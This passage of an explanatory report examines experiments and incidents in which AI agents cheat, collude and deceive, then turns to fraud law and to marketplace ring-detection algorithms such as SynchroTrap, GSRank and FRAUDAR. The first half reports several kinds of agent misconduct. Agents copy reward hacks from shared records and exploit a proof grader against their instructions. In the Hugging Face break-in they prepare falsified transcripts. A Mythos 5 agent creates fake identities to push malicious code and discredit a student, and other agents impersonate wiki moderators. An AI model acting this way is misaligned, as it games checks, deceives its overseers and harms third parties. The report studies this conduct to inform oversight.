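Giving agents a rule they can follow also helps. When Cahyono told the pairs that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work, the partners accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. But allowing longer messages may not fully restore checking. Even when agents could send complete logs, untrained Qwen agents accepted work without one in 35 to 48% of verdicts, depending on how strictly Luo and colleagues compared the texts.

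### Copying a cheat from a teammate

Examples had a much stronger effect in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that deliberately produced the wrong answer.

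Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling teams that code that passed the visible tests would be labelled as accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when they were given that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when it was left out.

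In later rounds, agents cheated mainly by copying earlier cheats. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then tested the effect directly by planting a cheat in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

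A cheat in the record shows other agents how to cheat and gives them a reason to think that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated these two effects by changing only the record's comments about the code. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Approval increases copying, but many agents copy a cheat without it.

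Vaid favours permission as the explanation, and supports it with measurements inside the small model Llama-3.1-8B. These used a program trained to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this adds only a little to the evidence from the experiments with labels.

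Persuasion made no difference, as 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater endorsed its method in the team chat and 54 of 84 cheated when it stayed silent. If sellers behave the same way, a seller that profits from a false listing would not need to recommend it to others, as long as they can see the listing and that it sold. A market operator would then gain little by closing the channel where sellers talk to each other while successful listings remain public.

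Vaid's agents may have differed from Cahyono's newcomers because the examples they saw were more useful. A Vaid agent that had failed the faulty test could see code that passed it and try the same approach against the visible tests itself. Once the reward had stopped, Cahyono's newcomers saw a partner accept summaries but had no sign that this achieved anything. They also didn't need an example to show them how to write "accept".

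Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid did not label any submission as accepted. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for other agents.

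However, the cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where none of 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. As in the verification game, the practice carried over mostly through the full record of what had happened, and much less through a summary of it.

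One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted by reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't establish which company's models are safest in a group.

### Cheats and whistle-blowers among 100 agents

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheat that spread among agents in a Google DeepMind experiment, though the researchers had not planted it. They gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared set of 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved, and an automatic grader checked the proofs. The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the grader would detect any attempt to bypass it.

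Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, that the agents had correctly solved 37 problems after 57 minutes. Then an agent called prover-theta found that it could get past the grader by overriding the notation a problem was written in. Within 27 minutes, agents using this trick had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the trick despite the instructions |
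| Converts | 5 | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistle-blowers | 24 | Refused to use it and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed it |

Only 14% of the agents cheated, but most never had the chance, so the share willing to cheat may have been higher. Of the 38 that knew about the trick, 14 used it (37%) and 24 opposed it (63%). The cheating stopped because there were no problems left. In a longer run, more agents might have adopted the trick, and perhaps more would have reported it. These results come from a single run with one model.

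The trick spread mainly through a shared library, where the system automatically published every successful proof. No agent had to recommend it, although some later passed it on in messages. Some agents saw from the library that false proofs had passed the grader, and concluded that cheating was safe and the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Competition gave agents another motive to cheat, because each problem left the pool as soon as someone solved it. Honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on to agents that had put in much less effort.

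Agents that objected used the same public channels. One called prover-rho announced on the message board that other agents had solved all the problems with notation tricks, and called the conference "a sham". Others objected more quietly, including prover-beta, which alerted its peers in private, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and wrote in its journal that it would stop proving theorems until integrity was restored. Several agents, including some that had used the trick themselves, proposed technical fixes to the grader.

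None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was reading the feedback channel as the reports came in, and agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or punish the agent that had submitted it. Clark suggests that shared channels can also help people monitor agents for deception. In this run there was plenty of evidence, and someone watching the board could probably have halted the experiment within minutes.

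Vaid's experiments suggest that the timing of the warnings also mattered. In those teams, an honest agent could post a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. After reading the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did. DeepMind's whistle-blowers were in the latter situation, because the grader had already accepted the false proofs when they spoke up.

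Warnings can reduce copying, and a second warning can reduce it further. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat if nobody objected, 12 did so after one warning, and 2 after two. In the networks of 256 agents, warnings held cheating to 12%, compared with 30% without them. But a note that an honest agent left in the record itself, above its own code, had almost no effect. Objections seem to work better when they reach other agents as messages before the system has approved the cheat.

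### Other simulated groups

Groups of agents can fail in similar ways in other kinds of work. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents that competed for shared resources, handed work down a chain or made collective decisions. The groups reproduced familiar failures of human societies without being told to, and the study concludes that safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent this. Vaid's results support that conclusion, since the same model with the same instructions behaved well alone but badly in a group. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports that agents worked together to get around safety restrictions in eight simulations. Emergence AI ran these simulations itself, so the results need independent confirmation.

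The agents in *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) are assigned to defraud others on a simulated social platform, so the experiment can show how much damage cooperating fraudsters do, but not whether honest agents would join them. For the same reason, Karten and colleagues' used-car market could not show whether independent sellers would form a ring.

### Bengio's explanation

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio offers a general explanation of why agents cheated on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. He wrote it after a series of incidents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. According to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), he attributes the behaviour to how companies train the models. When Bengio writes that a system "tries" to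 do something, he is describing only its behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness.

Models first learn to imitate human writing. Companies then train them by reinforcement, rewarding them for completing tasks and for giving answers approved by human evaluators or by systems that predict those evaluators' judgements. Nobody can specify every acceptable behaviour exactly, so the rewards leave room for interpretation, and more capable agents are better at finding interpretations that suit them. Bengio connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

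The agents' notes in the verification game fit this account well. One Qwen agent wrote that it should interpret the demand for a complete log as a demand for sufficient evidence. Another, running on Qwen3.8-27B, reasoned that the instruction was only a guideline and that accepting would maximise its gain.

A further control by Shi, Zhang and Yang shows that the size of the reward is not the only factor. According to Rzeczpospolita, when the researchers rewarded agents simply for approving, mutual approval by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. An agent acting only to maximise points should have approved everything, since every approval now earned a reward. The newspaper concludes that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by a higher purpose, in this case judging the work correctly. This is close to Bengio's point about convenient readings of the rules. A simpler possibility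 is that the model may have recognised the reward as a test of its honesty, since a reward for mere approval looks like a bribe. The result also concerns only one model.

Cahyono's results are harder to explain by reward-seeking, because pairs kept approving unchecked work after reading that the reward had ended. Past training may have made the agents quick to adopt a rewarded habit, but their memory of the earlier tasks sustained it. When Cahyono erased that memory, the same trained models went back to obeying the rule.

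Bengio's mechanisms also apply to each agent separately, so they better explain why one agent might cheat than why many cheat together. GPT-5.6 Luna agents had the same training in both conditions, but 7% cheated when working alone and 94% did when they saw a cheat that had been accepted. The conditions differed in what the agents were shown about other agents. Imitation learned from human writing could be part of the reason, and Vaid likewise suggests that models have picked up the human tendency to conform to a group. The experiments are consistent with that idea but don't test it, because none varied how the models learned from human text.

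## Cases outside simulations: agent incidents and fraud enforcement

As of 7 October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of independently run AI seller agents coordinating false claims on a real marketplace. This is only weak evidence that such coordination isn't happening. Marketplace operators can see listings and payments, but they usually can't see messages that sellers' agents exchange elsewhere, and they may not know which listings an agent wrote.

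The closest marketplace cases do not show AI agents coordinating to deceive. The Decoder's *Amazon's AI shopping tool lists products without seller permission* reports that Amazon's "Buy For Me" tool listed independent shops' goods without their consent and illustrated a vinyl sticker with a photo of pants. These errors came from one company's tool, and the shops had no part in them. Digital Trends' *Amazon and Walmart’s AI can spot fake ‘Made in USA’ labels* describes third-party sellers on both sites who falsely claim that their goods are American. Many sellers make this claim, but each has its own reason to do so. Nothing in the article suggests that they coordinated or that AI agents wrote the claims.

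### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark, some of which were unintentionally impossible to solve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

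OpenAI says it wants its agents to stay isolated from one another in most tests, and that it did not intend to release the main model involved. Ownership records would be misleading here, because all the agents had one owner but organised themselves through messages that OpenAI had not authorised.

The messages are clear evidence of coordination. About 37,000 of them shared information or ideas, and 19,000 contained questions or requests. Agents also assigned each other work and used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep others from interfering with shared resources. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could verify messages sent under their names.

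Agents usually joined the attack without being ordered to, however. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help other agents (an agent could have several motives). Most seem to have read about the attack on the board and decided to join for their own reasons.

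Two agents appear to have independently thought of setting up a personal mailbox on the board, about five hours apart. A later agent copied the idea after looking inside an existing mailbox.

It is less clear whether the agents deceived anyone. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts (the records of their actions) and reject answers obtained by cheating. Many therefore worked together on ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, but the entries it saw were small tests. One produced the output "SPOOFTEST", which was unlikely to fool anyone.

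The agents were preparing to evade a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. They had coordinated to prepare a deception, though METR did not establish whether any of them used it to submit a false result.

Attempts to deceive people were rarer. Some agents gave malicious contributions innocuous descriptions, which counts as deception under a behavioural definition. In one case, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. But no agent alerted a human to the attack, and METR found only three to six that considered reporting misconduct. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, most agents that noticed the cheat objected to it.

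These findings about deception are uncertain. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the same model accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident. METR acknowledges that it would have had difficulty noticing if the model's analysis was misleading, and that it may have missed more skilful falsification.

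OpenAI had an earlier opportunity to stop the agents from communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a security alert on 27 June to agents using a message board, but decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

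Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used public websites, including a small German wiki run by volunteers, to share answers to a web search task. The collusion.wiki report *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 of their posts. The agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators, which is a clearer case of deception than most of the messages in the Hugging Face incident. The investigators believe that a different group of agents was involved in that incident.

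### One agent posing as several people

In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a case in which one agent posed as several people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them as part of a single agent's sustained effort.

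A Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student named Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer, and the agent then used a separate account to discredit him. The maintainer rejected the code.

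These Sybil identities might have looked to the maintainer like several people who independently agreed. The attempt failed partly because someone outside the agent's control had looked at the code.

Some agents in the exercise also cooperated across separate runs. One agent left public messages on the software platform GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

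Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, but the test conditions probably contributed. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But in other runs, agents misbehaved despite having the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real, and knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

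### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers a much larger record of agents talking to each other in public. But the number of accounts is a poor measure of how many independent parties took part. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers traced the site's 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human accounts, or about 88 agents each.

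In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and labelled 18.3% as harmful. Most of these fell into a "manipulative" category that 10a Labs warns may be too broad. Only 1.5% of all posts were malicious in a stricter sense, such as scams or attempts to steal passwords. The study also found two spam campaigns, which at their peak produced about 5,000 posts in one minute.

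None of this shows that agents decided to deceive, because people could also post through the agents' accounts. Even when an agent wrote a post by itself, its owner had usually written the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. 10a Labs calls this "delegated agency" and does not try to separate human posts from agents' posts.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tries to separate them by timing. Agents on Moltbook typically wake up on a schedule, for example every four hours, whereas a person may prompt one at any time. Li therefore measures how irregular the gaps between an account's posts are:

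coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

An account with gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours has a coefficient of about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of about 1.1. Li classifies accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

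As a check, Li looked at activity after Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that people actively steering their agents noticed the outage and logged them in again first. But many regular accounts were also active in the days after the restart, which Li explains by saying that scheduled agents needed no manual login and returned before people did. These explanations contradict each other, which weakens the check.

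The timing of posts also can't show who chose the claims in them. If an owner writes a false advertisement and schedules it to post every four hours, Li's method will label the account autonomous. An agent that posts in response to unpredictable events will look human-influenced even if nobody is prompting it.

Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost all on a single day, which is the most striking sign of coordination. When at least two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. But their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which Li admits could point to several operators. Separate programs monitoring the same feed of new posts could also produce short gaps. Common control is plausible, but the posts alone don't prove it. Li also does not show that the comments made false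 claims.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents under shared control by checking for duplicate text, similar names, posts made at the same times and accounts that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one of these signs. In the largest case, 136 names posted the same text 2,411 times, but the text was a command for creating a digital token, so agents with different owners might have posted it independently to get the token.

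Similar posts on the site could come from social pressure among agents as well as from a shared owner. *MoltNet* (2026) tracked 148,000 agents for a month and found that they adopted the norms of the communities they posted in and enforced them on others.

### Rules against fake reviews and anonymous sellers

Authorities already have rules against human-run schemes in which one party poses as many. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, 16 CFR Part 465, took effect in October 2024. It prohibits a business from writing or selling a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also prohibits buying such reviews if the business knew or should have known they were false. The rule applies whether a person or an AI system writes the review. To obtain a civil penalty, the Commission must also show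 that the business knew it was breaking the rule, or that the circumstances imply it knew.

The UK's ban on fake reviews, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, took effect in April 2025. It covers anyone who submits or commissions a fake review, and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority does not have to show that a fake review changed anyone's decision to buy. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

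Before a business can sell through an online marketplace, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the marketplace to collect its contact details, identity document, payment account details and any trade registration number, and to make its best efforts to check that they are reliable. These records are needed to tell whether ten seller accounts belong to ten independent sellers or to one owner. But the checks don't cover private individuals who sell, and small marketplaces are exempt. One person could also pass the checks by using several companies with separate bank accounts.

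The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against the cosmetics company Sunday Riley shows what an authority had to prove before the US rule existed. The Commission alleged that the company's founder and staff had reviewed their own products under false names on the retailer Sephora's website. In one email, the founder told employees to create three accounts each under different identities, always give five stars, and vote down negative reviews. After Sephora removed some reviews, the company allegedly began hiding its IP addresses.

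Under the general US law against deceptive practices, the Commission had to show that the reviews were likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choice. It did not need to prove an intent to deceive, which a behavioural definition of deception does not require either. It also did not need to prove an agreement between the employees, because the company was responsible for all of them. The emails made it much easier to connect the accounts to the company. Sunday Riley settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the evidence.

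### RealPage and shared software

In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend prices to all of them. The case did not depend on anyone lying to tenants.

Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, the government had to prove an agreement that unreasonably restrained trade. Each landlord had a contract with RealPage, so the government did not need to show that the landlords had spoken to one another. It still needed economic evidence that these arrangements harmed competition in particular rental markets.

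In a separate case, renters also alleged an agreement among the landlords themselves. A federal court in Tennessee allowed much of their case to proceed in December 2023. The judge gave weight to each landlord's decision to hand over its data knowing that its competitors would do the same. RealPage denied wrongdoing, and in November 2025 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with the company. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and would allow it to train only on confidential data at least twelve months old.

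Showing that companies used the same software is not enough to prove a case against them. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. If ten shops rent their selling agent from one vendor, a court would probably ask whether the agent used one shop's private information to advise another.

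### Why agreement is hard to prove

Sellers often have lawful reasons to act alike. They face the same costs and customers, and each may match a rival's price because it expects to lose sales otherwise. US courts therefore do not treat parallel conduct as sufficient proof of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't proceed with a case based only on parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. They must also allege facts that suggest an agreement, such as secret meetings or behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

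An agreement is harder to infer among AI agents. If ten copies of one model raised their prices within minutes of each other, a court could not safely conclude that they had agreed to do so.

False claims are easier to pursue than high prices because an authority doesn't have to prove that the sellers coordinated. A price-fixing case requires proof of an agreement, since a seller may lawfully charge $10 for a charger if it chose the price alone. But advertising a bad charger as a good one is deceptive even if no other seller does it, so an authority could act against each of the ten sellers separately. It would need evidence of coordination mainly to find an organiser or to hold one seller responsible for what the others did.

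Message logs can supply this evidence by showing who proposed a plan, who accepted it, and whether they agreed before acting. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices with other sellers, using pricing software to carry out their agreement. The case resembles coordination by seller agents on a real marketplace, but people made the agreement and it involved no false product claim. In a related British case, one of two poster sellers reported the arrangement in return for immunity. An AI agent's account may be less reliable than a person's, since several models in Zeng and Rudzicz's tests falsely denied accepting a secret tool.

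Logs are useful only if someone keeps them and knows where to look. The agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated through a system meant for installing software, so an investigator who searched only chat messages would have missed what they wrote. When OpenAI replaced an earlier version of that system on 6 July, it erased the messages that agents had left there.

### Who answers for an agent's claims

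An AI agent can't own money or pay a fine, so responsibility has to fall on a person or company, most obviously the business that uses the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision does not bind other courts. The Consumer Federation of America's *From AI Chatbots to Fake Sellers* similarly argues that businesses should not escape responsibility just because an AI system generated the information.

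The legal responsibility of the company that supplies the agent is less settled. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed reviews with little input from the user. The agency set aside the order in December 2025 after concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation. RealPage, by contrast, allegedly collected competitors' data and used it in its recommendations. A vendor that tells its selling agents to exaggerate would be easier to hold responsible than one whose customers misuse a general tool.

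The law would be hardest to apply if two sellers' agents agreed to fix prices or support each other's false claims without either owner knowing. US law does not require proof that an owner intended the false claims to deceive, although not knowing about them could protect the owner from some penalties. Price fixing is more difficult because the law requires an agreement between separate parties, and courts have not settled whether two programs can make one for owners who never discussed it. Criminal charges would be harder still because US prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant intended to take part.

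## How marketplaces find rings of dishonest sellers and reviewers

A marketplace can act on weaker evidence than a court needs. If ten accounts are probably working together to mislead buyers, the marketplace can delete their reviews or suspend the accounts under its terms, without proving that anyone made an agreement. Researchers have worked on finding such groups for more than two decades, and the methods below all target rings run by people.

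### How sellers buy reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Research assistants joined the groups and, over nine months, recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for fake reviews. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups with around 16,000 members each, though one person could belong to several.

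A seller posts a picture of the product, and an interested reviewer replies. The seller sends search terms instead of a link, because a link could alert Amazon. The reviewer finds the product, pays for it and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also pays a commission, which averages $6.24. Sellers want reviewers in the United States who have posted reviews before. They encourage long reviews with photos and usually ask the reviewer to wait ten days before posting.

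When a seller recruits people to write fake reviews, Amazon labels the reviews as verified purchases because the reviewers did buy the product. The reviewers are also real people with their own homes, phones and bank accounts. A seller who writes fake reviews from several of its own accounts leaves different traces, so no single signal detects both schemes.

### Identity, payment and shared devices

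EU law requires larger marketplaces to carry out identity and payment checks, which catch Sybil identities if the owner uses the same document or bank account twice. The checks miss separate owners who have agreed to deceive, and an owner who registers each account in the name of a different relative or company. They also create paperwork and delay for honest sellers, some of whom lack the right documents. A couple who run two unrelated shops from one bank account may also look like a ring.

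Shared devices and internet (IP) addresses can link accounts registered under different names. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes 450 Facebook accounts that promoted diet pills by uploading spam photos. Over a week, these accounts used only a few IP addresses and switched between them together. A random sample of 450 ordinary accounts uploaded photos from a much more varied set of addresses.

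A shared IP address is weak evidence of collusion by itself, because everyone on an office or university network may have the same one. Most IP addresses used to log in to Facebook had fewer than 100 users per day, but a few had more than 100,000. Blocking a busy address to stop a few dishonest users would also shut out many honest ones.

Rings can also pay to avoid sharing IP addresses. Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos note in *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes* (2017) that fraudsters buy dedicated IP addresses along with large pools of fake accounts. The roughly two million malicious accounts that Cao and colleagues found had used about 1.2 million addresses.

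### Accounts that act at the same time

Fake reviewers often review the same products within a short period, which *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* calls co-bursting. Honest reviews also come in bursts, for example after a product launch or a sale, so a detector that reacts to any sudden rise in reviews will flag honest sellers too.

SynchroTrap, the system that Cao and colleagues built for Facebook, looks for accounts that keep acting together. It records each action as an account, a time and an object, which might be the page that the account liked or the IP address it used. Two actions by different accounts match if they have the same object and happen close together, for example within an hour. The program then calculates how similar each pair of accounts is:

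similarity = matched actions / (actions by A + actions by B − matched actions).

Suppose two accounts have each written ten reviews, and eight of these match. Their similarity score is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67. If their only match were a review of the same new phone on the day it came out, the score would be 1/19, or about 0.05, so a single coincidence adds little to the score.

SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are in the same cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. An honest account can therefore join a cluster because it resembles one member. Facebook reduced this risk by ignoring clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. It also cancelled an account's actions only if they matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster.

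Facebook used SynchroTrap on page likes, app installations, photo uploads and logins, and on Instagram follows. In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's other systems had missed about 1.9 million of them, although Facebook had no earlier system to compare with for photo uploads and app installations. Facebook's security staff examined random samples from each of the five uses and judged at least 99% of the sampled accounts malicious in each.

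That result comes from the company's own staff and doesn't include how many malicious accounts the system missed. The 200-account minimum would also exclude a marketplace ring of ten charger sellers. A marketplace could lower the minimum, but the system would then flag more small groups of honest accounts that happen to behave alike.

A ring can try to avoid detection by spreading its actions over more hours. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of accounts that could act on one object without being detected. With one-hour windows over a week, the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the proof offers no practical protection, although the true limit may be much lower. They argue more convincingly that a ring that works slowly earns less, because customers who buy fake followers or reviews usually set a deadline and machines cost money to rent.

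### Near-identical text

Copying is the easiest way to produce many reviews. Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012), in *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, compared eight signals of group fraud on Amazon and found that similar wording within a group best separated fake groups from innocent ones. About 90% of the innocent groups had almost no similarity between their reviews.

Different wording is much weaker evidence of honesty. Mukherjee and colleagues describe three accounts that gave five stars to the same three software products. All nine reviews were dated 4 or 8 December 2004, when the products had few other reviews, and the accounts had reviewed nothing else. But the nine texts did not resemble each other, and five had received only "helpful" votes, so each reviewer looked genuine until compared with the other two.

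Brett Hollenbeck, one of the economists who studied the Facebook groups, says in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews* that many programs trained on the text of reviews are bad at detecting fakes. Fake reviewers get paid only if their reviews pass Amazon's filter, so they try to sound authentic. AI writing tools also make it almost free to reword a review.

Text matching can also hurt honest sellers. Independent shops that paste in the manufacturer's description will have identical listings, and many satisfied customers write similar short reviews, such as "works well, arrived on time".

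### Reviewers who keep meeting

People often buy the same product, but a group of people who keep reviewing the same products is more suspicious. Mukherjee and colleagues searched for such groups in 109,518 Amazon reviews by 53,469 reviewers. Their program listed the reviewers of each product, then found every set of two or more reviewers who appeared together on at least three lists. This method, called frequent itemset mining, produced 7,052 groups.

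Many of these groups were coincidences, because people with similar tastes buy similar things. Someone who reviews an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad will share those products with many strangers. The program therefore scored each group on eight signals:

- how close together its members posted
- how far their ratings differed from other people's
- how much they copied each other
- how much each member reused their own reviews
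- how early they reviewed a product
- what share of the product's reviewers they made up
- how many members the group had
- how many products they had in common

Most of the scores are simple fractions. The score for timing, for example, is

1 − (time between first and last review / 2.87 months),

and groups that take longer than 2.87 months score zero. The three software reviewers took four days, which gives a score of about 0.95.

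The last step, GSRank, uses the connections between groups, their members and the products they reviewed. Every group starts with a suspicion score of 0.5. A product's score increases if suspicious groups reviewed it, a reviewer's score increases if they reviewed such products, and a group's score increases if its members are suspicious. The program repeats these three updates until the scores converge.

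To test the ranking, Mukherjee and colleagues asked eight employees of the shopping sites Rediff Shopping and eBay.in to judge 2,431 of the groups. The judges considered 62% of them innocent, so repeatedly reviewing the same products is far from proof of fraud. The table shows how well different kinds of evidence reproduced the judges' decisions. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen fake group above a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would score 0.5.

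| Evidence | Best score |
|---|---|
| Words and grammar of the reviews | 0.72 |
| Behaviour of individual members | 0.74 |
| The eight group signals | 0.85 |
| GSRank, which also uses the connections | 0.93 |

Looking at the group clearly helps. But the 0.93 is probably too high, because the judges had received a list of warning signs that included reviews posted close together, which GSRank also uses. The judges also saw only groups that the program had already found, so the test can't measure how many rings the program missed.

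GSRank can rate honest reviewers as more suspicious if they happen to buy several products that a ring is promoting. It also can't distinguish several people working together from one person with several accounts, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't try to do so.

### Searching for dense blocks

Group mining requires every member of a group to have reviewed the same products. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, use a looser test that still works if each member has reviewed only some of them. They draw a network in which every account and every product is a node, and each review is a link between an account and a product. In its simplest form, the density of a set of nodes is

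density = links inside the set / nodes in the set.

If five accounts all review the same four products, they form 20 links over 9 nodes, a density of 2.2 links per node. If another five accounts write 20 reviews of 20 different products, they form 20 links over 25 nodes, a density of 0.8.

FRAUDAR finds the dense set by repeatedly removing the least suspicious node, which in this example is the one with the fewest links, and recalculating. With both groups in one marketplace, the network has 40 links over 34 nodes, a density of about 1.2. The 20 scattered products have one link each, so the program removes them first, then removes their reviewers once those reviewers have no links left. This leaves the nine nodes of the ring, with a density of 2.2.

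The program has no rule for stopping there, so it keeps removing nodes until none are left. Removing one of the ring's accounts also removes four links, which leaves 16 links among 8 nodes, a density of 2.0, and the density keeps falling after that. FRAUDAR then returns the densest set it encountered, which is the ring. In larger networks, it may miss the densest set, but Hooi and colleagues prove that the set it returns is always at least half as dense.

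Rings often also review popular, legitimate products to look normal. This tactic, called camouflage, doesn't lower the density of links within the ring, because those reviews link to products outside it.

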